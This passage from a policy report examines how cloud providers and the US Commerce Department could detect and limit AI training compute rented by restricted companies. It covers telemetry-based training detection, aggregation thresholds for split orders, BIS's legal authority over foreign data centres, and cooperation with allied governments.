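| Activity inside each machine | Some providers do | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed | The type of work and a closer estimate of compute |
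| Code, training data and model settings | Not normally | Not applicable unless the provider gains access | Exactly what the customer is doing |

The records that determine the bill are the most trustworthy. They can also rule out some activities. For example, a customer that has never rented more than 100 chips from a provider cannot have trained a frontier model there, whatever software it ran.

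Distinguishing training from inference, which means running a finished model, takes more information. During training, a model processes examples, calculates how to change its weights to reduce its errors, and applies the changes. It repeats this cycle many thousands of times. Inference needs only the first part. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to have several recognisable features:

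- tens of thousands of chips in one fast network
- chips that stay busy at a fairly constant level
- regular patterns of communication between machines
- little traffic with the outside internet

A chatbot service would look different, because its users constantly send questions from outside and are more active at some hours than others.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider begin with the customer's description of its work. The provider would then run an automatic check on the largest jobs and investigate when the result was uncertain or contradicted the description. Smaller customers would need no check.

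To estimate how much compute a customer has used, a provider can start from the bill:

total operations = number of chips × top speed per chip × seconds rented × share of top speed achieved

A customer who rents 5,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40 per cent of their top speed for eight-bit numbers would perform about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Even at full speed, the chips could not exceed 2.6 × 10²⁵, so the provider can be sure that this rental alone did not reach the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110.

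The provider can narrow the estimate by measuring how many instructions the chips carry out, which counters on the chips record, and how much data flows to and from their memory. Power use is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. All of these measurements give an upper limit for any one model, since the customer may have used some of the compute for something else.

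Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of compute use as well as the total. A developer might train part of a model with one provider and finish it with another, so that neither sees a total above the threshold, but each would still see an unusually high rate.

### How reliably can a monitor recognise training?

Heim and colleagues relied on earlier research in which software identified AI workloads of ten designs with 95 per cent accuracy. They cautioned that researchers had mostly generated the data themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that real customers' work varies much more. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant that an innocent customer was reported to a regulator.

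Later studies have tested harder cases. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine basic readings that Nvidia chips already supply, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained software to decide whether each run was training. The software classified 98.2 per cent of runs correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work.

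That can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider's customers carry out 100 training runs and 10,000 other jobs. At these rates, the software would correctly flag 99 training runs and wrongly flag 306 other jobs, so about three out of four flags would be mistakes. A provider that checked only jobs on more than 1,000 chips would have far fewer flags to investigate. It could also raise the software's threshold for flagging a job, but would then miss more training runs.

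Some customers may disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, and their software's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest ones. They also distinguish customers, who rent chips, from operators, who own them. A customer controls only its own software, so the provider can trust the readings it takes. But an operator could tamper with the readings before an inspector saw them, which matters if a small provider is cooperating with a restricted company. In that case, the inspector would need tamper-resistant hardware or a separate instrument.

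Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a different method, clamping a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recording while the chip trained models, ran them and did unrelated work. Their software distinguished these three activities with 97 per cent accuracy from five-second recordings, even for models it had not encountered.

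In tests of four kinds of disguise, an improved detector caught training at least 99 per cent of the time under three of them, without having seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, and adding a further test raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A developer that lost 69 per cent of its speed would need more than three times as many chips to finish on time, and the provider would almost certainly notice the extra chips when billing for them.

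*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a way to check an operator's declaration of what its chips are doing. The software learns what permitted work looks like in a chip's supply current and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so an inspector would have to look for many chips raising the alarm together. Kimpson also found that incomplete or corrupt recordings of the permitted work could undermine the method.

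One power meter for a whole data centre would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes looking for the regular rhythm of a large training run in the building's power use. The paper tests this on simulated data, because real measurements were not available, and assumes that one large job dominates the site. Training runs might be harder to detect in a cloud data centre with hundreds of medium-sized customers.

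These results are encouraging for detecting ordinary training by a customer who isn't trying to hide it. The evidence is weaker for an operator with thousands of chips who is determined to hide it, because both sensor studies worked at the scale of a single chip and needed physical access to it.

Recognising training matters more for oversight schemes that require reports of large training runs than for the main threshold in the November 2026 rule, which counts a restricted company's access whether it trains models or runs them. But measurements of power or memory use cannot show who will receive the finished model.

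### The privacy objection

Customers have good reason to worry about monitoring. AI developers guard their methods, and their cloud provider may be developing competing models. Even without reading a customer's files, a provider might learn when a rival is about to finish a model. Heim and colleagues accept that some technical records could expose details of a customer's data. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks.

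The usual reply is that providers can limit what they collect and whom they monitor. Heim and colleagues would leave most customers alone and have providers contact the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Rahman and Tajdari's method uses readings taken only once a second and never accesses the customer's code, data or weights.

That reply works well for chip counts and hours, which a provider must keep anyway. It is less convincing for a sensor that takes 10 million readings a second, as Gargiulo and Kulp's did. But their detector was nearly as accurate at 1/256 of that rate, so an inspector might not need such detailed recordings.

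Some questions can't be answered without the customer's help, such as which data went into a model. Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove the answer without revealing anything else. It runs the work in a sealed part of the chip that can issue a signed statement about what happened there. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has yet fully validated these techniques in commercial use, so a rule-maker can't depend on them today.

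### How the threshold treats split orders

Even a provider that knows exactly who its customers are can see only its own share of their compute. Take the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for a data centre or a group of linked ones, and suppose ten unlinked data centres each rent 700 H100s to restricted companies:

700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400 TPP at each site

7,000 × 15,832 = 110,824,000 TPP in total

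No site exceeds the threshold, but together they supply more than nine times that amount. Now suppose a single data centre rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated restricted companies:

900 × 15,832 = 14,248,800 TPP

This site exceeds the threshold if BIS adds the three customers together, as its plural "companies" suggests.

If one developer were behind all ten rentals in the first example, it would have 7,000 chips. At 40 per cent of their top speed, and with no loss from spreading the work, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven months. No customer in the second example has more than 300 chips. Unless the ten sites count as linked, counting by site can require a licence for the second arrangement but not for the first, which is more worrying.

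### When would separate sites count as linked?

Whether sites are linked depends largely on how the customer uses them. To train one model at ten sites, a developer has to keep ten copies of it synchronized. In the usual method, groups of chips work on different data and combine their changes to the model after every training step, often within seconds. This needs very fast connections, so developers prefer to have all their chips in one place.

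Newer methods let each site take many training steps on its own before the sites combine their changes. When a model called INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, the sites combined them only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

Sites that exchange data less often need much less bandwidth. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and a site sends one byte for each, or 10 gigabytes per exchange. Spread over 38 minutes, that is about 35 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage. Sending the same amount every ten seconds would take 8 gigabits per second. A model with 500 billion parameters would need about 1.8 gigabits per second even with exchanges 38 minutes apart, so its traffic would be easier to notice.

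*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents. It also cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity between chips. According to the survey, large training runs could become much harder to detect within a decade if this progress continues.

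Ten billion parameters is still small. Gargiulo and Kulp trained models of up to 21 billion parameters on a single chip, though only in short tests. The start-ups have shown that training across continents works, but training a frontier model that way would be much harder.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) assumes that a developer has at most 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary 100-megabit connection at each site, while the authorities search for hidden sites using network traffic, power and water use, and satellite images. BIS's November 2026 threshold is much looser, allowing about 47 times as many chips at each site and setting no limit on connection speed. Rule-makers should therefore not assume that keeping each site small will prevent joint training.

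Joint training would probably make the ten sites linked under BIS's definition, since they would share the work on one model and repeatedly copy its weights to one another. This is uncertain because the exchanges could be rare and might pass through the customer's own software. Holland & Knight describes linked sites as operating like a single pooled resource. If the ten data centres had different owners, those owners might not realise that the description applied to them, and each might see only its own part of the training. BIS could remove the doubt by stating that joint training links sites no matter who arranges the connection.

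A developer running separate experiments, by contrast, could try ten model designs at ten sites and compare the results afterwards, without the machines exchanging anything during the work. Running a finished model also needs little contact between sites, because each can store its own copy and answer its own users. But if software sent each question to the least busy site, the sites would be balancing their workloads, and that might be enough to link them under Katten's looser wording.

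This leaves a lot of useful compute outside the definition. If a developer uses two to four times as much compute in total as the training itself takes, as Egan and Heim suggest, half to three-quarters of its compute goes to other work, much of which could run at unlinked sites.

### Counting by site, customer or corporate group

A rule could instead add up the compute that each customer rents everywhere, or that a parent company and all its subsidiaries rent together. The three methods give different results for the same number of chips. In this table, "over" means above the current threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, and all the companies are restricted.

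| Arrangement | By site | By customer | By corporate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company rents 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites | Under | Over (7,000 chips) | Over (7,000 chips) |
| Ten subsidiaries of one company each rent 700 H100s at a different unlinked site | Under | Under | Over (7,000 chips) |
| Ten unrelated companies each rent 700 H100s at a different unlinked site | Under | Under | Under |
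| Three unrelated companies each rent 300 H100s at one site | Over (900 chips) | Under | Under |

Counting by site is the easiest method to apply because each provider can do it from its own bills. It also limits how much compute restricted companies can gather in one place, even if they secretly work together. But it ignores any compute a customer rents elsewhere.

Counting by customer would catch a company that split its orders but placed them all under its own name. It would also spare a data centre with several small, unrelated customers. But a company with many subsidiaries could still keep each one below the threshold.

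Counting by corporate group best serves the purpose of denying compute to restricted companies, because a parent can tell its subsidiaries to share results and staff. It also depends most on accurate ownership tracing. If a provider failed to connect three of the ten subsidiaries to their parent, the group's total would fall from 7,000 chips to 4,900. That is still well over the threshold, so a few mistakes would not necessarily bring a group below it. A spin-off with no remaining ownership tie would not be counted at all.

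A rule could combine the methods. The site count could still trigger the licence requirement, because a data centre can apply it on its own, and a group count could trigger a government review. For oversight, the government would also need to know the total number of operations over time.

### What shared records would add

No provider in the ten-site example can calculate the 7,000-chip total unless it learns what the others have rented out. A short record listing the customer, its ultimate parent company, the number and type of chips, the location and the dates would be enough. If all ten providers sent such records to one agency, the agency could add up the chips without seeing any of the customer's work.

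Shared records could also reveal a training run split across cloud providers. One provider may notice regular bursts of data going to an unfamiliar internet address, and another provider's records could show that the address belongs to a customer in its own data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that monitoring data volumes and addresses might expose such a run, but says this would probably be difficult if cloud providers don't share information.

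Sharing would help even if each provider's monitoring were unreliable. Rahman and Tajdari note that catching a split run depends on each provider recognising the training on its own chips. If each of ten providers had a 43 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that all ten missed it would be less than half a per cent. The real chance would be higher because the same disguise might fool all ten, but a provider that became suspicious could still prompt the others to look again.

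Sharing customer lists is difficult because providers don't want rivals to know who their customers are. It could also make it easier for providers to divide up the market. Egan and Heim asked the US government to explain what antitrust law allows. Sending the records to an agency instead would avoid most of this problem, but customers would have to trust the agency with commercially sensitive information. Heim and colleagues point out that providers already exchange some information with other companies to prevent fraud.

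An agency could reduce the risk by having providers replace each parent company's name with a code and revealing the name only when the group's total passed the threshold. Every provider would have to use the same code for the same parent, which again requires them to trace ownership correctly. If a false owner deceived a provider, the provider's records would count toward the wrong total.

The total would also leave out chips rented from providers that don't report. If four of the ten data centres sent no records, the agency would count 4,200 chips instead of 7,000. If nine sent none, it would see a single rental of 700 chips and have no reason to investigate.

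## Can one country's rules bind providers abroad?

An agency can add up rentals only from providers that send it records, and a provider in Norway or Malaysia has no obvious reason to send any to the US government. BIS can change that only if Congress has given it power over rented compute and the provider has something to lose by ignoring it. Whether Congress has given BIS that power is in doubt, partly because of what BIS used to tell cloud companies.

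### The advisory opinions and the 2025 guidance

In October 2008 a company asked how the EAR applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied the following January that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

BIS added two reservations that matter more now than they did then. First, "US persons" (the EAR's term for American companies and individuals) still needed a licence to provide a service if they knew it would directly help certain countries build missiles, or help anyone build chemical or biological weapons. Second, limits attached to exported hardware continued to apply. Some computers had left the United States under a licence exception that barred citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, even remotely.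 A cloud company that bought such a computer had to comply with the bar, even though its service was unregulated. BIS made an exception for clouds that spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer had reached.

US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. According to Latham & Watkins, BIS decided in its 2011 opinion that a cloud provider did not need an export licence for foreign IT staff who could see its customers' controlled data, because the provider was not the exporter of that data.

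BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the 2009 reasoning to finished software. A foreign customer using a program on an American server sends data and gets processed data back, but never receives the program. Even a foreign government could use certain encryption software this way without a licence.

In 2013, BIS was the only main US export agency that had issued formal guidance on cloud computing (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013), so its opinions were influential. But each opinion answered a particular company's question, and none of those questions was about renting thousands of chips to a Chinese AI developer. Latham & Watkins stress that BIS never intended the opinions as a complete set of rules.

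BIS came closer to that case in May 2025, in what it called an update to the opinions. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists three activities that may need a licence:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for a company headquartered in China or another restricted country
- changing the use of chips that a provider already has, so that they train such models
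- supporting such training as a US person

The licence requirement applied only if somebody knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider that trained a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would therefore have had a good argument that it needed no licence. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that such guidance is not regulation, although it raised how much checking BIS expected.

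### What "for an entity" meant in 2023

BIS now argues that some commercial rentals have been illegal since 2023. Its October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. According to WilmerHale, BIS reads this as covering both chips that such a company buys and chips in a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. BIS wants companies that have broken the rule to report themselves.

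Suppose a supplier shipped 1,000 H100s to a Thai data centre in March 2024, knowing that a Chinese company would rent 600 of them. On BIS's reading, the supplier needed a licence. If the data centre had instead ordered 10,000 chips and rented 4,000 to the same company, the supplier would not have needed one under this test, even though the Chinese company would have had far more compute.

Ordinary language gives BIS some support. If a Chinese company picks the chips, commits to paying for them for five years and is the only customer to use them, it's natural to say the supplier shipped them for that company.

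But BIS's statements from 2023 suggest that it did not think its controls covered rentals. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) quotes the agency as worrying in that year's rulemaking that China could use rented compute to undermine the 2022 controls, and as writing that it "continues to evaluate" how to respond. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) reports that BIS also asked the public how it should deal with IaaS. If the same rule had already prohibited the largest rentals, BIS would probably have said so when it asked.

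The lawyers who found the 2023 quotation have since complained in The National Law Review that BIS is applying its prohibition retroactively. The law firm Wiley states in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US controls did not bar remote access before November 2026. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, in *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), says only that they "arguably" did not.

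BIS can reply that its 2023 remarks were about renting in general, while its current reading of the rule covers only data centres that mostly serve one restricted company. The rule can be read that way, but it is hard to see how a supplier in 2024 could have known that the threshold was 50 per cent.

Suppliers may still not know how to apply the 50 per cent test. Steptoe says BIS's reading covers a restricted company that is the exclusive or primary user of "the item", and thinks this could cause trouble for bare-metal servers, which a provider rents out whole to one customer. A Chinese company that rents one server is its exclusive user if the item is the server, but uses only a tiny share if BIS looks at the whole data centre, as WilmerHale's quotation suggests.

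### Is BIS regulating hardware or a service?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, as well as certain activities of US persons. RASA would add remote access to that list. For now, BIS has to find a legal basis for its new control on rentals, in section 744.24, in one of the existing categories.

BIS presents section 744.24 as a control on hardware. The licence covers sending chips to a data centre or changing their use there, and BIS's May 2025 statement had already defined a change of end use or end user as an in-country transfer. The 2009 opinion also offers some support, because under it limits on who may use an exported computer can bind a cloud company even when the cloud service itself is unregulated. BIS gave up on those limits for large clouds because nobody could tell which machine a customer had used,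 but a threshold in aggregate TPP can be applied without knowing that.

Attaching conditions to chip export licences, the option Tan described, would give BIS less power than it now claims, because a chip that reached Norway without needing a licence would have no conditions attached.

WilmerHale objects that BIS appears to be regulating a service that non-US persons provide. In the earlier example, a Norwegian data centre rents 1,000 of its installed H100s to a new Chinese customer. If the Norwegian company is the end user and cloud rental is the end use, neither has changed, and BIS is only telling a foreign company whom it may serve. The 2018 Act's power over people's activities doesn't cover the company, because it is not a US person.

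The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a remote customer counts as a user of the chip. In 2009 BIS treated the customer as receiving a service but no hardware. An agency can change its interpretation, but the new one must still be consistent with the statute.

BIS's earlier support for RASA makes its position harder to defend. So does Senator McCormick's statement that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign developers train models on remote chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said instead that the bill "makes it clear" that export law covers cloud compute, which could mean that Congress would only be confirming an existing power. Both remarks, quoted by Latham & Watkins, are weak evidence of what Congress intended in 2018, because they concern a later bill that has not become law.

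If BIS is regulating hardware, it can control rentals abroad without RASA and would need the bill mainly for chips inside the United States. If it is regulating a service, section 744.24 exceeds its powers at least until the bill passes. The House also passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, so critics can point out that Congress has now twice considered granting this power without doing so. This doesn't prove that BIS lacks the power, since bills stall for many reasons.

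Passing RASA would remove much of the doubt about future rentals, but it would not settle what "for an entity" meant in 2023. The 2009 position still holds for smaller rentals and most ordinary cloud services. Wiley says the new rule narrows that position but does not entirely overturn it.

A foreign provider could win the legal argument about section 744.24 in court and still lose its supply of chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if they had not violated the EAR.

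### How US law follows a foreign-made chip

A Taiwanese foundry can make an advanced chip, a Malaysian factory can build it into a server and a Norwegian data centre can install it without the chip ever entering the United States. BIS can still claim jurisdiction. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* lists four kinds of item that US export law covers:

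- items of US origin
- items that somebody exports from the United States
- foreign-made items with more than a minimum share of US content
- certain foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of US technology or production equipment

The last category, which comes from the foreign direct product rule, extends furthest. It can cover a chip with no American parts if the designer used American software or the factory used equipment designed in the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* calls this "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, it kept the version of this rule that applies to advanced chips going anywhere in the world, according to Morrison Foerster.

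For the third category, the general minimum is 25 per cent American content by value, or 10 per cent for sanctioned countries. Suppose a French company builds $1 million of controlled American chips into a computing system worth $5 million and sells it to a data centre in Brazil. American content is 20 per cent, so the EAR would not cover the sale under the general rule. Section 744.24 removes that exemption if the company knows that the data centre will rent more than the permitted amount to restricted companies. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because BIS looks through the finished product to the chips inside it.

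These rules put almost any data centre with the chips AI developers want within BIS's claimed jurisdiction. But BIS has no police powers abroad, so to make a foreign provider comply, it usually has to threaten to withhold something the provider wants from the United States.

### Where the leverage ends

The next generation of chips is the most valuable thing BIS can withhold. The strength of this threat depends on what a provider runs and what it plans to buy.

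| Foreign provider | Does BIS claim power over its chips? | What can BIS threaten? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents out Nvidia chips and wants newer ones | Yes | Its future supply, which it needs to compete |
| Rents out Nvidia chips but plans no more purchases | Yes | Replacement parts, servers and other American goods |
| Rents out only Huawei chips | Yes, in most cases | Its financing and other American goods |
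| Rents out chips made without US technology | No | Little, unless it needs the United States for something else |

BIS made its claim over Huawei's chips in another document from May 2025. It warned that advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910 series, were probably made with US technology and without the necessary licence, so using them anywhere could violate the EAR. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) concludes that a data centre wanting to comply would have to stop using these chips until it or its supplier got BIS's permission.

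BIS probably could not enforce this prohibition against a provider with Huawei chips, Chinese customers and a Chinese bank, which has no Nvidia deliveries to lose. The prohibition also covers financing, so a lender with business in the United States might hesitate, but the provider can choose a lender without any.

Few providers outside China can switch to Chinese chips today, because Chinese makers have very few AI chips to spare for export. Tan warns that this could change if American rules make American chips too troublesome to own. Checking customers raises a data centre's costs and may lose it business, so some foreign owners might gradually switch to Chinese suppliers. He also notes that Southeast Asia's market for rented data-centre space is likely to grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. If the new data centres used Chinese chips,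 the United States would lose leverage in one of the main places where it now wants to use it.

BIS has also threatened host countries, saying it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. According to Steptoe, the possible penalties include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status for the country in the US export control system. BIS could also put people and companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The threat to host countries gives BIS some leverage over a provider that needs nothing from the United States, as long as the provider's government needs something from it.

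### What other governments have done

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country to another destination. Companies must give at least 30 days' notice if the chips are not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, according to Profit's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* describes a wider duty that also covers chips entering Malaysia.

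American pressure probably played a part. The United States had threatened Malaysia with a 25 per cent tariff and warned it about goods that other countries routed through its ports. An analyst in Kuala Lumpur told Wong that the trade ministry was trying to avoid becoming a target of chip controls.

The permit rule helps the ministry catch someone who ships 500 chips to China, but it doesn't apply to a Chinese company that rents 500 chips in Johor and leaves them there. The ministry had said in June 2025 that it was examining reports of a Chinese company training language models on Nvidia servers in Malaysia, but the rule doesn't address that kind of use.

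In November 2026, days before BIS released its rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced a disclosure duty that would give the ministry a better idea of which chips are in the country. If data centres declared 50,000 imported chips and the ministry had issued permits for 5,000 to leave, about 45,000 should still be in Malaysia. The ministry could then look for any that were missing.

Singapore has used its laws against fraud and false statements. Its inquiry into Megaspeed concerned declarations about where servers were going. An earlier fraud case in Singapore led Malaysia to investigate servers that may have contained restricted chips, according to Profit. Singapore can pursue such cases without enforcing any American rule, because lying about a shipment is itself an offence. But a data centre that openly rents chips to a Chinese company has made no false statement to prosecute. Indonesian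 police have also raided a Megaspeed subsidiary, where they found empty server racks.

Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that BIS considers a country's own enforcement when it reviews licence applications, which gives the five countries that need chip licences a reason to strengthen theirs. But a Brazilian or Thai ministry may also have Chinese investment to protect, such as TikTok's infrastructure project in Thailand.

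China can retaliate against the United States too. In 2025 Washington extended its export controls to subsidiaries majority-owned by Chinese companies, and Beijing responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports. Tan writes that American tariffs also prompted the restrictions, and that both governments then suspended their measures for a year. In 2026 Beijing has publicly protested Nvidia's reported limit on Chinese customers and the chip bills in Congress, and Tan thinks it could restrict critical exports again at any time.

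The European Union has so far complained mainly about being treated as a risk. In May 2025 the European Commission welcomed the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it said would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, a spokesman said that EU countries should be able to buy advanced American chips without limits. The November 2026 rule answers only part of this complaint. A German provider with European customers needs no licence under section 744.24, but its supplier will still ask for information about those customers. If the provider rents enough chips to a Chinese company, it needs permission from the US government, whatever the German government or the EU thinks of the deal.

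Japan faces the same issue over Tencent's deal with a Japanese provider. The rental is far above the threshold, so BIS would decide whether the provider could keep a $1.2 billion customer.

### Can BIS check what providers do?

BIS already has trouble checking hardware, and checking who rents it, as the rental rule requires, is harder. An inspector can count 1,000 chips to see whether they are still in Malaysia. To find out who is renting them, the inspector has to read contracts and account records, which the data centre can refuse to hand over unless a local authority compels it. The renters can also change the day after the visit.

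Even simple inspections would take a lot of staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 foreign data centres have enough chips to exceed the threshold, and that each inspection takes two officers one week, including travel. Visiting every site once a year would take 600 officer-weeks. If an officer works 46 weeks a year, BIS would need about 13 people who did nothing else. It would need more staff to review licence applications from the five countries and for large rentals, which it has promised to consider case by case.

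BIS moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List 26 months after a BIS official visited one of the company's data centres in Malaysia. Staffing may not explain all of that delay, which could also reflect a criminal investigation or political hesitation. But a developer that can finish a training run in ten weeks could complete several in that time. The $122 million budget increase that ITI supported could pay for more inspectors and analysts, but it would not give them the right to enter a foreign data centre.

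BIS has reduced its workload by making suppliers do much of the checking. This is one of the stronger parts of the rule, because a data centre that would ignore a letter from BIS may answer Nvidia's questions to get its next delivery. Suppliers must also warn buyers in writing, which makes it harder for a buyer to claim later that it did not know it needed a licence. The method works less well when a reseller has no long-term business to protect or a data centre supplies convincing but false records.

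### Acting alone or with allies

The United States can act faster alone. BIS released its rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later with one threshold for every foreign country. A negotiated agreement could have taken years, and host governments have reasons to delay or weaken it because their data centres earn money from Chinese customers, some of it under long contracts.

A unilateral rule can also hurt companies in friendly countries that had no say in it. In a separate part of the November 2026 rule, BIS limited which chip designers can qualify as "authorized", which makes it easier for foundries to make and ship their chips. Holland & Knight points out that designers headquartered in Israel cannot get this status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained of a similar effect from the AI Diffusion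 Rule, telling the Senate that it had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily rely on the United States for AI.

Matching rules in allied countries would solve several problems that BIS can't solve alone. A Japanese regulator could enter a data centre in Osaka, demand its customer records and take the operator to court. The regulator would not have to show that the chips depended on American technology, so its rule could cover Huawei's chips as easily as Nvidia's. It would also act under Japanese law, so doubt about how much authority Congress has given BIS would not affect it.

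This approach works only if every country takes part and enforces the rule with similar effort. If Japan refused Tencent's rental but another country approved it, Tencent would move its business there. Offshore bank deposits moved in much the same way when governments signed treaties one pair at a time. Countries could also leave gaps by counting differently. A company renting 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites would be far over a limit that Japan applied per customer, but under one that Norway applied per site.

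American law would be an obstacle to an agreement. Because section 744.24 leaves out data centres in the United States, Japan could fairly ask why it should turn away a customer that an American cloud company is allowed to accept. RASA would let BIS remove that difference. Tan argues for closing the domestic and overseas routes together, because closing only the overseas route would give Chinese companies a reason to rent in the United States.

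The two approaches can also be combined. For example, BIS could waive the licence requirement for data centres in countries that identify large customers, share the records and refuse the same rentals. Malaysia would then get an exemption in return for its permits and disclosure rules, and BIS could send its inspectors to places where nobody else was checking.
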